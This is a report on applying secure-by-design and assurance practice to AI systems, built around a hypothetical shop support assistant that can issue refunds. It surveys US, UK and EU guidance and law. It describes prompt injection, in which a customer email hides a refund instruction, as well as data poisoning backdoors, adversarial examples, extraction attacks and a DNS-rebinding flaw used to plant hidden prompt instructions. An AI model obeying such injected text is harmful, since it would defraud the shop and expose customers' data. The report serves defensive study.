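# Secure-by-design principles for AI systems and the relation of AI assurance to cybersecurity

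## What secure by design and assurance mean, and how machine learning differs

Secure by design is an approach to making software and other technology in which the manufacturer builds security into a product from conception to retirement and takes responsibility for how secure it is once customers are using it. Assurance means producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about a system, such as the claim that no outsider can read a hospital's records. Engineers developed both ideas for conventional software. Both are harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because most AI products now contain a model whose behaviour comes from data and whose failures engineers do not understand well. Some specialists treat AI assurance as a branch of cybersecurity, the practice of defending computers and data against attack, and would extend its existing methods. Others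 think models need security methods of their own, and still others think security is only part of what AI assurance has to cover.

Suppose a software company sells online shops a support assistant built around a language model. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and can issue refunds. A system like this, in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, is called an AI agent. The assistant can make ordinary mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order, and it can also go wrong because someone wrote an email designed to make it do so.

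### From design principles to the maker's responsibility

The engineering advice behind secure by design is about fifty years old. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave eight principles for designing systems that protect stored information from unauthorised use or change. The list came out of practice. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had published five principles in 1974 that he saw at work in Multics, an early multi-user computer system whose builders put significant effort into security.

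Least privilege, the best known of the eight, gives each component only the access its task needs. The support assistant might have permission to refund the order under discussion, up to some limit, but not to open the payroll. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless it has been granted, so a forgotten setting locks people out instead of letting them in. Both principles limit in advance what a mistake or a hostile program can do.

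Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for system designers, and their principles do not address who bears the cost of a poor design. For a long time customers bore it, which was the main complaint of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, guidance for software manufacturers published in April 2023. The agencies want to end the practice in which a manufacturer ships a product, someone finds a vulnerability, and customers install the fix at their own expense.

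CISA defines a product as secure by design if its maker built it to protect "reasonably" against malicious actors who want to get into devices, data and connected infrastructure. The agencies still expect such products to have vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can exploit). But a large share of vulnerabilities comes from a small number of root causes, so a maker who removes one cause removes a whole class of attack. In SQL injection, the standard example, an attacker types database commands into a box meant for a name or an address, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command. The agencies count memory-safe programming languages as secure by design because these rule out a family of errors. They consider fuzzing (feeding a program many odd inputs to see what breaks) helpful for old code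 but insufficient by itself.

A companion principle, secure by default, means that the product is safe to use as delivered, with no extra settings or payment. CISA compares this to the seatbelts that come with every new car. It has since named multi-factor authentication and activity logs among the features that should come at no extra charge. For the assistant, a refund limit should be on when the shop installs the product, and should not be available only in the premium version.

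In October 2023 CISA's *Secure-by-Design* (2023) announced an expanded edition, with 17 US and international partners. It addresses makers of AI software and models by name, and CISA puts its three principles as follows:

1. Take ownership of customer security outcomes. A maker should judge its work by what happens to customers, and change the product accordingly.
2. Embrace radical transparency and accountability. Makers should publish complete and accurate records of the vulnerabilities in their products. The April text adds a warning against counting such records as a black mark, since they are also a sign that people are testing the code.
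3. Lead from the top. Technical staff can find the problems, but senior executives decide whether security comes before features and speed to market.

Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that the guidance is voluntary, though observers saw it as a step towards the Biden administration's aim of making manufacturers liable for vulnerabilities. More than 200 manufacturers have signed a related pledge. The principles set out who should be responsible for security, and conventional software has established techniques for meeting that responsibility, such as parameterised queries. The principles do not settle whether machine learning has comparable techniques.

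### Assurance and the claims it supports

A maker who accepts responsibility for an outcome needs a way to know what the outcome is. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, has published several definitions of assurance, which differ slightly. Some define it as the grounds for confidence that a set of security controls works. A broader one, which NIST takes from an international standard, defines it as grounds for justified confidence that "a claim has been or will be achieved", and an accompanying note allows for safety claims as well as security claims. NIST's *System Assurance* entry covers confidence both that a system functions as intended and that it is free of exploitable vulnerabilities.

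AI assurance is part of cybersecurity under the narrow definition, while under the broad one security is one of several subjects that assurance covers. Some of the disagreement between specialists is probably about the word, but not all of it, because the choice of claims determines what evidence a maker has to collect.

"The assistant is secure" is too vague a claim to support. "The assistant cannot refund more than £50 without a person's approval" is specific enough, and an engineer could largely establish it by reading the code that enforces the limit. "Fewer than one refund in a thousand goes to the wrong order" is also specific enough, but reading the code cannot establish it. Somebody has to run the assistant on a large, realistic sample of emails and count the refunds that go to the wrong order.

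Security claims also need a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can do and what they want. CISA tells manufacturers to write one for each product during development. For the assistant, a first attempt might describe an attacker who has an ordinary email account, can send unlimited messages, cannot see the company's code or access its servers, and wants money or other customers' addresses. A defence that works against this attacker may do nothing against a disgruntled employee who can edit the training data, so a security claim is hard to assess without a threat model.

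The established methods for gathering evidence about software are called TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. *AI Red Teaming*, by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, dates their use back more than four decades. Testing runs the system and records what it does, and evaluation judges the results. Verification checks the product against its specification. Validation confirms with objective evidence that the product meets the requirements of a specific intended use, according to a definition that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes from an international standard. A product can pass verification and fail validation if its makers built what the specification described but the specification was wrong. Verification also requires a specification, which is a real problem in machine learning.

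### Safety and security

Spring and Bawa quote NIST's definitions of security and safety. Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts "designed to cause harm or damage to a system". A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety from security by intention, treating unintentional failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. NIST's wording separates them less neatly because its definition of safety does not mention causes. A danger therefore counts against safety whether or not an attacker produced it, and safety and security can fail together.

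The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine for cancer patients, had a failure of safety alone. Spring and Bawa recall that flaws in its software led to several deaths in 1986. The fault was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order, often unpredictably, and no attack was involved. A failure of security alone would occur if someone questioned a model trained on medical records until it reproduced a patient's entry. This would breach the patient's confidentiality, but the leak itself would not endanger life, health or property. Tampering with road signs could cause a failure of both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made a sign-reading model fail by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Deliberately doing this to a stop sign in front of a self-driving car would be an attack on the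 system and could cause a collision.

The support assistant is harder to classify. If the model confuses two order numbers and pays the wrong customer, there is no attacker, so it isn't a security failure. Property is at risk, which makes it a safety failure on a literal reading of NIST, though most engineers would call the assistant unreliable. NIST's framework for managing AI risk, now under revision, also covers reliability. Its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include "safe", "secure and resilient", and "valid and reliable", the last of which is the basis for the other six.

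NIST's *Glossary* page explains that these definitions are meant to make people aware of the several meanings in use, not to declare one of them correct. CISA's April 2023 guidance, for instance, uses "safety" to mean protecting customers from malicious cyber activity, which is security under NIST's definitions.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules explicitly, for example that the assistant refunds any order under £50 that is more than ten days late. A colleague can read that rule, compare it with the shop's policy and correct it.

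A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large collection of adjustable numbers inside it, called weights. Developers choose the form of the function and the data, and a training algorithm sets the numbers. The simplest version is supervised learning, which uses examples that come with the right answer. Write xᵢ for an old customer email, yᵢ for the decision a clerk made about it, f(xᵢ; w) for the model's output when its weights are w, and L for a loss function, which scores how far the output is from the clerk's decision. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over n examples small:

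minimise over w: (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

After training, the model's method for telling a good complaint from a bad one is spread across its weights rather than written in any line of code. A developer can read every weight and still be unable to predict what the model will do with a new email.

The formula also leaves a gap in assurance because it covers only n particular emails. Developers expect the pattern to carry over to new emails, and it mostly does, but no document specifies the correct output for every message a customer might send. If the company could write such a document, it might not need the model. Verification works in the usual way for the parts of the assistant's behaviour that do have a specification, such as the £50 limit, but developers have no complete specification to verify the rest against.

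Language models go through more stages. In the typical sequence Vassilev and colleagues describe, developers first train the model on a large body of internet text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They then train it further on a smaller set of good answers. Finally, people compare outputs, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and more training pushes the language model towards outputs that score well. Developers use these later stages to curb harmful behaviour that the model picked up earlier. The company selling the assistant often takes a model that another firm has already put through all these stages, adds written instructions and connects it to the shop's order system. "The maker" in CISA's sense may therefore be two or more companies, and official guidance has to divide the duties over the product's life between them.

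Security is also less certain in machine learning. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no such information-theoretic proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, which leaves those defences vulnerable to newly discovered attacks.

### The main attacks on models

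In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats security by design as still applying to machine learning, but developers have to learn a new set of threats in addition to the old ones. Someone who steals an administrator's password can still take over the support assistant without knowing anything about models. NIST's current catalogue of the new threats, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

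An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output, such as the road signs with stickers on them. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries to the model and don't require access to its internals. Criminals may not use sophisticated methods at all. Researchers who examined attempts to evade a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages found that the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

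Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data to change how the finished model behaves. Developers gather much of that data from the open web, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains listed in a dataset and replace their contents. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a chosen word or phrase appears.

In an extraction attack, the attacker questions a model and tries to use its answers to recover training data, as with the medical records, or to reconstruct the model's design and weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite results in which certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%.

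Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that a language model treats as an instruction. It is specific to models that follow written instructions, and it works because they receive their instructions and the material they are working on through the same channel. A customer could write to the support assistant about a late parcel and add a sentence, phrased as if it came from the shop, ordering a full refund on every recent purchase. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, but whether it can be fixed in a similar way is disputed.

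In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity and exclude failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy. Designers have to plan for those as well. NCSC asks them to work out what would happen to the whole system if a model's error rate suddenly rose, whether because of an attack, unfamiliar inputs or data that had drifted over time, and how anyone would find out. It adds that they cannot rely on the model itself to detect the increase.

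## What official guidance asks of the makers of AI products

At least three companies are involved in the support assistant: the AI laboratory that trained the language model, the software company that built the assistant on it, and the shop that uses the assistant and answers to the customers. The software company rents the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another over the internet. In November 2023 NCSC and CISA published joint guidelines for secure AI system development, which 23 cybersecurity organisations backed, according to Spring and Stanley (2024) in *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI*. The guidelines mainly address the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which here is the software company.

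The agencies reason that users of an AI component usually cannot see enough of it to judge its risks. Its supplier should therefore take responsibility for security further down the chain, so the laboratory has duties to the software company, which in turn has duties to the shop. If a supplier cannot remove a risk, it has to tell its customers what they are accepting and how to use the component securely. This duty to inform rarely matters for SQL injection, which a maker can remove, but it may be the maker's main duty for prompt injection. The shop then carries a risk that the maker has only described. The maker takes less ownership of security in that case than CISA's general principles suggest, though the arrangement is probably honest about what the maker can do.

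The UK government followed in January 2025 with an AI cyber security code of practice. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains how to apply the code's thirteen principles to several imagined products. One is a small retailer's chatbot, built on another firm's model, that recommends products and tracks orders. It is nearly the same as the support assistant, but it cannot issue refunds.

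### Design

Before choosing a model, the company should be confident that AI suits the task. It suits some parts of the assistant's job better than others. Making sense of a rambling complaint takes a language model, but ordinary code can work out whether a parcel is more than ten days late by subtracting one date from another. Using code for that calculation removes one possible source of model error.

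Threat modelling is ordinary software practice, but the 2023 guidelines broaden it. Under them, the company should consider what would happen to the system, its users and wider society if the model "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", and a model can behave unexpectedly without an attacker. The assistant's threat model would cover an email with a hidden instruction, a break-in at the laboratory, and a run of wrong refunds caused by a change in how customers phrased their complaints.

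The choice of model is also a security decision. The company could train its own, adapt an existing one or rent one. If it rents, the laboratory has to protect the weights, so the agencies ask the company to investigate the laboratory's security and control what data it sends there. They add that simpler models can be easier to interpret. A small classifier that sorted emails into "late", "damaged" and "other" would be easier to check than a large language model but could not write the replies, and the agencies let the company decide how to weigh that trade-off.

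The agencies want makers to restrict the actions a model can trigger, using fail-safes outside the model where necessary. The £50 refund limit therefore belongs in the payment code, where an email cannot alter it. The agencies also want makers to explain riskier capabilities and have customers opt in to them, which suggests that the assistant should ship with refunds switched off. These measures apply the established principles of least privilege and fail-safe defaults to a component that reads messages from strangers and may follow instructions in them. Engineers disagree about how far such limits can contain a model that an attacker has hijacked.

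### Development

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. When someone finds a flaw in a shared library, makers with good inventories can quickly find which of their products contain it. Sotiropoulos describes a machine-learning version that also catalogues models, datasets, parameters and training configurations. If a public dataset turned out to have been poisoned, the laboratory could look up which models it had trained on that data. A programmer can usually replace a faulty library, but removing a dataset's influence from a finished model may mean training it again.

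Provenance, the record of where data came from, matters more for a model than for most software. A false entry in a conventional program's customer database produces a wrong answer about that customer, but if the company fine-tunes its model (trains it further) on ten thousand old emails and the clerks' decisions about them, a few hundred false entries could change how the assistant treats everybody. Training data partly determines how a model behaves, as source code does for a conventional program, so it needs similar protection against tampering.

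NIST's Secure Software Development Framework sets out good practice for developers of software in general, and in July 2024 NIST published a supplement for generative AI, SP 800-218A. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the supplement as identifying the model artefacts that are critical for security and good practices for securing them. Much of the supplement adds notes on AI to the framework's existing practices. Its one new practice is for developers to confirm the integrity of data before using it to train, test or fine-tune a model, which includes looking for signs of poisoning and tracking the data's origin where known.

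Model files pose a more familiar danger. Some file formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can carry program code alongside the numbers that make up a model, and that code runs when the file is opened. An attacker could publish a useful model in such a format and take over the computer of anyone who loaded it. The 2023 guidelines tell developers to treat other people's models as untrusted code, scan them and open them in isolation. A format that stores only the numbers, such as safetensors, removes this route of attack, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves, which is a danger specific to AI models.

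The agencies also want the company to document its prompts, the written instructions it gives the model, and keep them under version control alongside models and data, so that it can return to a known good state after a compromise. A sentence telling the assistant to be generous with loyal customers might cost the shop more than a bug would, and someone could change it without touching any code. The agencies want logs protected too. The assistant's logs will be full of customers' names, addresses and complaints, which makes them valuable to a thief as well as to an investigator.

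### Deployment and operation

Much of the advice on deployment would also apply to ordinary software, such as a payroll system. The agencies say the company should control access to its servers, keep sensitive code and data in separate environments, prepare for incidents and give customers good audit logs. They also ask for controls that detect and block extraction attacks, which are made through the model's normal interface. Limiting how many messages one address can send to the assistant would be a start, but it would not stop an attacker with many addresses.

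Developers should compute a cryptographic hash of a model file as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one weight changes. A company that receives the file can recompute the hash to check whether anyone altered the model on the way, as conventional software makers already allow for their downloads. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the developer produced. If an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the check will still pass, because the backdoor was in the model before the developer computed the hash.

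The 2023 guidelines call for security evaluation before release, including red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Tests of safety and fairness are outside the guidelines' scope. The company could therefore follow them in full and still not know how often the assistant refunds the wrong order, or whether it is less generous to customers who write poor English.

Once the assistant is running, the company should watch its outputs for sudden and gradual changes and, within the limits of privacy law, log its inputs. Engineers who monitor conventional software mostly look for crashes, slow responses and intruders. A model can respond promptly, raise no errors and still make worse decisions than it did last month, so someone also has to measure the quality of its decisions.

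Updates are difficult for a similar reason. The agencies repeat the standard security advice to install them automatically. But they also warn that a change to data, models or prompts can change how a system behaves, and they ask makers to treat major updates as new versions and let customers try them first. If the laboratory replaces the model behind its API overnight, the new model may resist last month's prompt injections better but be worse at telling one order number from another. The company tested its product with the old model, so its results may not hold for the new one. Versioned APIs help because the company can stay on the old model while it tests the new one, but until it switches, it goes without any security improvements in the new model.

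The duty to disclose flaws is almost the same for AI as for conventional software. Makers should let outside researchers look for vulnerabilities, provide a way to report them and publish bulletins about what the researchers find. What a bulletin about a model should contain is less clear. A bulletin about a software library can name the version with a memory error so that customers know what to replace, but the tendency to sometimes obey instructions in emails is common to many AI products and can't be tied to particular versions.

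### Retirement

The 2023 guidelines say little about the end of a product's life beyond asking makers to plan for decommissioning. The UK code devotes a separate principle to it. A developer or operator that retires a model or system must securely dispose of the relevant data and configuration details, and must involve whoever is responsible for the data. A similar duty applies when it hands a model or its training data to another company.

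When the shop cancels its subscription, the software company would need to delete the order history and the logs. If it had fine-tuned a model on the shop's emails, it would also need to delete the fine-tuned weights, because an attacker might extract some of the emails from them. If the laboratory hosts the fine-tuned model, the company has to ask the laboratory to delete it, and probably has little to rely on beyond a contract and the laboratory's confirmation.

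Most of these duties would be familiar to someone who had never worked with an AI model. Spring and Stanley headed one of their slides "Generative AI is Software", and NIST describes its security controls as managing AI risk with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". In 2026 the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) took further the argument that AI can be secured like other software. The guidance supports this argument well for access, storage, inventories and incident response. Checking data for poisoning, watching for extraction and retesting behaviour after an update are specific to AI models, and the guidance on these is usually less exact. It identifies the risks but does not specify how much checking is enough.

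### What is voluntary

None of the documents described so far binds a private company by itself. The 2023 guidelines are advice, and the UK code is voluntary. The code gained some standing when ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, turned it into a technical specification (TS 104 223) and then a European Standard (EN 304 223), which customers can write into their contracts. Sotiropoulos hopes that such specifications will inform assurance and certification programmes, but the guide does not cover how to verify that a product conforms, on the grounds that standards bodies have a separate process for that.

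SP 800-218A is also voluntary, though US officials once hoped to give it more force. Federal software suppliers were to sign a form attesting that they followed practices from NIST's general framework. In January 2024 Spring and Stanley proposed adding the generative AI practices to that form.

Two newer NIST projects remain unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of one of them, the Cyber AI Profile. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November its project page for the profile still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

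The other project is developing overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them to it. NIST proposes overlays for five uses of AI, and the one for a single AI agent would fit the support assistant. NIST had aimed to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. But at the start of December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only a concept paper and NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), which covers models that classify or forecast. The company selling the assistant therefore has no finished overlay to apply. Organisations will be free to use as much or as little of a finished overlay as they like.

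Both projects changed their names after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST has not altered its older documents, so each project now appears under two names. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for consistent terms among the themes of NIST's January workshop on the profile.

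In a passage addressed to government agencies, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for AI in safety-critical and homeland security uses to be secure by design, robust and resilient, and able to detect shifts in performance and possible attacks such as data poisoning. It directs the Defense Department to keep refining its frameworks for responsible and generative AI, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. These provisions do not cover a shop's support assistant, but a company selling to those agencies might face the same requirements as conditions of purchase.

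### What EU law requires

Two EU laws create binding duties. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software products with or without AI. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, even if the standards are still not ready by then.

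| Duty | Applies from | Does it reach the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system (AI Act, Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (CRA, Article 14) | 11 September 2026 | If it counts as a "product with digital elements" |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (AI Act, Article 15), for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Probably not |
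| The CRA's main security requirements | 11 December 2027 | If it counts as a "product with digital elements" |
| Article 15, for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | No |

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Where appropriate, the maker must address attacks including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article is one of the few binding texts written specifically for the weaknesses of models, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Legal 500's summary of the Annex III uses includes recruitment, credit, insurance, education and law enforcement, but not customer support. A small change to the product could make the article apply. For example, if the shop began letting the assistant decide which customers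 could pay in instalments, the company would have to ask whether it was now assessing creditworthiness.

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) overlap on cybersecurity. A high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. The maker must still show separately that the system meets Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness. For example, a maker of recruitment software could use its CRA paperwork to show that the software is protected against attacks, but would need other evidence that it ranks candidates accurately.

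Whether the CRA covers the assistant depends on how the company delivers it. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) says the law covers software that a customer installs, along with any remote processing that the product needs and that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for. Software that runs only on a remote server is not necessarily covered. The assistant might therefore not be covered if the shop reached it through a website, but probably would be if the staff used it through an app on their phones. Whether the law would also cover the laboratory's model, which the software company neither designed nor controls, is less clear.

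Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines where the CRA applies. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Once it has a fix, or some other way to reduce the risk, it has 14 days to file its final report. The duty starts with evidence of real exploitation, and Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a newly discovered flaw which nobody has maliciously used does not trigger it. A company therefore need not report a flaw just because a researcher shows it an email that makes the assistant issue refunds, but it probably must if fraudsters are already sending such emails. Lowering the refund limit might be the only measure available at first, and would presumably start the 14-day period.

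The main CRA requirement is harder to meet: from December 2027, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is a known weakness of language models in general, and no update has removed it. The company could argue that its refund limit and its checks on the model's actions leave an attacker with nothing worth exploiting. Regulators might accept this for a £50 refund but not for an assistant with access to every customer's address. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, the main requirements apply to products already on the market by then only if the maker substantially modifies them, although the reporting duty covers older products too. Replacing the assistant's model could well count as a substantial modification.

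### Evidence of adoption

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how widely the 2023 guidelines, the UK code or SP 800-218A have been adopted. CISA's secure-by-design pledge covers software in general, and signing it shows only what a company intends to do. Anyone surveying adoption would also have to decide what counts as following these documents, which have no agreed test of conformity and leave much to the maker's judgement. The CRA should lead to better records, since manufacturers will have to declare that their products conform and authorities will be able to check.

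## The view that AI assurance belongs inside cybersecurity

Some security specialists see no reason to invent new methods for AI when they already have methods for building, testing and repairing software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (August 2023), CISA officials Lai and Spring complained that people discuss AI with too much mysticism. They wrote that "AI is a type of software system" that does "fancy data processing". On this view, an AI maker owes its customers the same security as any other software maker does.

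Lai and Spring thought AI engineers had fallen behind on ordinary practice. They wanted flaws in AI products to have CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for specific vulnerabilities, and they wanted programs that open model files to guard against code hidden in them. Engineers who skip such work build up technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later. They called AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt. They accepted that some practices, such as data management, would need adapting, but wanted AI engineers to start with existing ones.

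They also accepted that some problems are specific to AI. An adversarial example resembles improper input validation, which is on the security community's list of common weaknesses, but engineers have to handle it differently in practice. Their main claim is that these problems matter mostly when the system around the model is "otherwise secure". Someone who crafts an adversarial example wants to change the model's output. Attackers can also do this by breaking into the computer that runs the model, and they have had decades of practice at that. For example, a fraudster who wants refunds from the support assistant could spend weeks looking for an email that fools the model, or could log in to the shop's order system with a stolen password. A better model would prevent very little of this fraud while the password still works.

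*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to red teaming. Attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is a model or a server, so a team imitating them has to test both. A literature review the paper draws on suggests that few teams do. None of the 69 papers on conventional red teaming reported exploiting an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teaming did, but none reported scanning for or exploiting ordinary vulnerabilities. Neither kind of team would be likely to find an attack that combined AI and conventional weaknesses, such as using a stolen password to plant text where an AI assistant will read it.

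### Attacks through ordinary flaws

Many attackers have not needed any knowledge of machine learning. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. By default it accepts connections only from that computer, but it does not ask for a password, so anyone can use it if the owner opens it to the internet. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes a survey by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. More than 48% of the exposed machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other systems. Criminals were already scanning for unprotected servers like these, testing the quality of their answers and reselling access at a discount, while the owners paid for the computing.

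In a later scan, on 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 examined the lists of models on 7,675 open Ollama servers and found traces of outsiders on 4,209 of them, or 54.8%, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address. The traces do not always reveal what the outsiders did. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers had automated the whole process with an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

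These attackers mostly wanted free computing. Two other findings support Lai and Spring's argument more closely, because they concern ordinary flaws that could let an attacker change what a model does. In *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026), the security company Intruder reports that many AI projects ship with authentication switched off, so they are not secure by default. It also found more than 90 exposed chatbots and workflows, in sectors including government and finance, whose prompts and connections a stranger could have rewritten. Intruder has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, but anyone can check a project's default settings in its source code.

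*NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes the other finding, a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw agent software. An attacker could exploit it with DNS rebinding, an established trick in which a web address points first to the attacker's server and then to the victim's own machine, so that the browser lets the attacker's page talk to programs there. The page could then reach the local model server and add hidden instructions to the template that surrounds every conversation. The security company Oasis disclosed the flaw, and Cross does not report any attacks that used it. The effect would be much like a permanent prompt injection, but the weakness is in the network settings, and engineers know how to repair it.

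This is good evidence that makers and users of AI products neglect basic security and that attackers take advantage. It is weaker evidence about which attacks matter most, because researchers can scan the internet for open servers but not for emails that have fooled an assistant. The priority Lai and Spring propose also depends on the product. The company selling the support assistant rents its model and may have no model server to leave open. Even after the company has dealt with passwords, permissions and updates, an attacker can still email the assistant, and the shop can't close that route because the assistant's job is to read emails from strangers. The system is then "otherwise secure" in Lai and Spring's sense, and by their reasoning the AI-specific problems should come next.

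### AI testing as software testing

In November 2024 Spring and Bawa extended the argument from security practice to testing. They treat AI red teaming as part of AI test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and AI TEVV as part of the TEVV that engineers have long used for software. They concede that testers need new tools and benchmarks for AI, but they regard these as tactical differences, "none so large as to warrant a drastically different approach", and think a parallel testing process would waste money. They support this with three comparisons between AI and older software.

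The first argument is that software has always had safety risks, and the example given is the Therac-25. The machine's full history supports this argument better than the short account offered with it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine's predecessor, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that was involved in two deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The error injured nobody on the Therac-20 because that machine also had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stopped the beam in a dangerous configuration whatever the computer did. When the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed the Therac-25, it relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware.

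AECL's engineers had little evidence for their high confidence in the software. Their 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. After the accidents, reviewers inspected the code that controlled scanning and energy selection. They found no path through it that would cause a failure, but it was so complex that they would not vouch for its reliability, and AECL fitted interlocks that worked independently of the computer. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that testing was unlikely to reveal every error that depended on an operator pressing keys at a precise moment, so designers had to prevent a catastrophe when the software failed.

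The company selling the support assistant is in a similar position. It has a component that usually works but that nobody can fully inspect or test, and the £50 limit in the payment code serves as an interlock. Leveson and Turner also insist that safety is a property of the system in which software is used, not of the software alone. The same language model might be harmless when drafting replies for a clerk to check but lose the company money when issuing refunds itself.

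Coding errors like the Therac-25's are an unusual cause of accidents, however. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, found that almost all software-related accidents came from wrong or incomplete requirements, which the software followed as written. Yet nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether programmers have implemented the requirements correctly. This both supports and weakens Spring and Bawa's argument. Missing requirements are an old problem, so AI is less novel than it seems, but software assurance has been weakest where model developers most need help.

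Their second comparison is with older software, which also needed testing for validity and reliability. Automated braking has to work on slippery roads, when a pedestrian steps out unexpectedly and when the driver is too close to the car in front. Its designers consider the physics of the car, estimate how often such events happen, choose a safety margin and then test whether the real car matches their assumptions.

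The need for testing is the same, and so is much of the statistics. The difference is how far a result extends beyond the tested cases. If a car stops in time at 40 and 60 kilometres an hour, on the same road and with the same brakes, physics gives an engineer good reason to expect that it will at 50. Nobody has an equivalent theory of customers' emails. The assistant might handle two complaints correctly and fail on a third that any clerk would place between them. The company can still estimate an error rate from a representative sample, but that rate is a poor guide to how the assistant will handle an email written specifically to cause an error.

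Spring and Bawa's third comparison is about unpredictability. They argue that conventional software, like an AI model, can respond differently to the same input or change its output completely after a small change in the input, though people often cite these behaviors as reasons AI needs its own methods. Race conditions make programs behave differently from one run to the next, and cryptographic programs use randomness on purpose. As an example of a small change with a large effect, they cite a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where altering one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of the machine.

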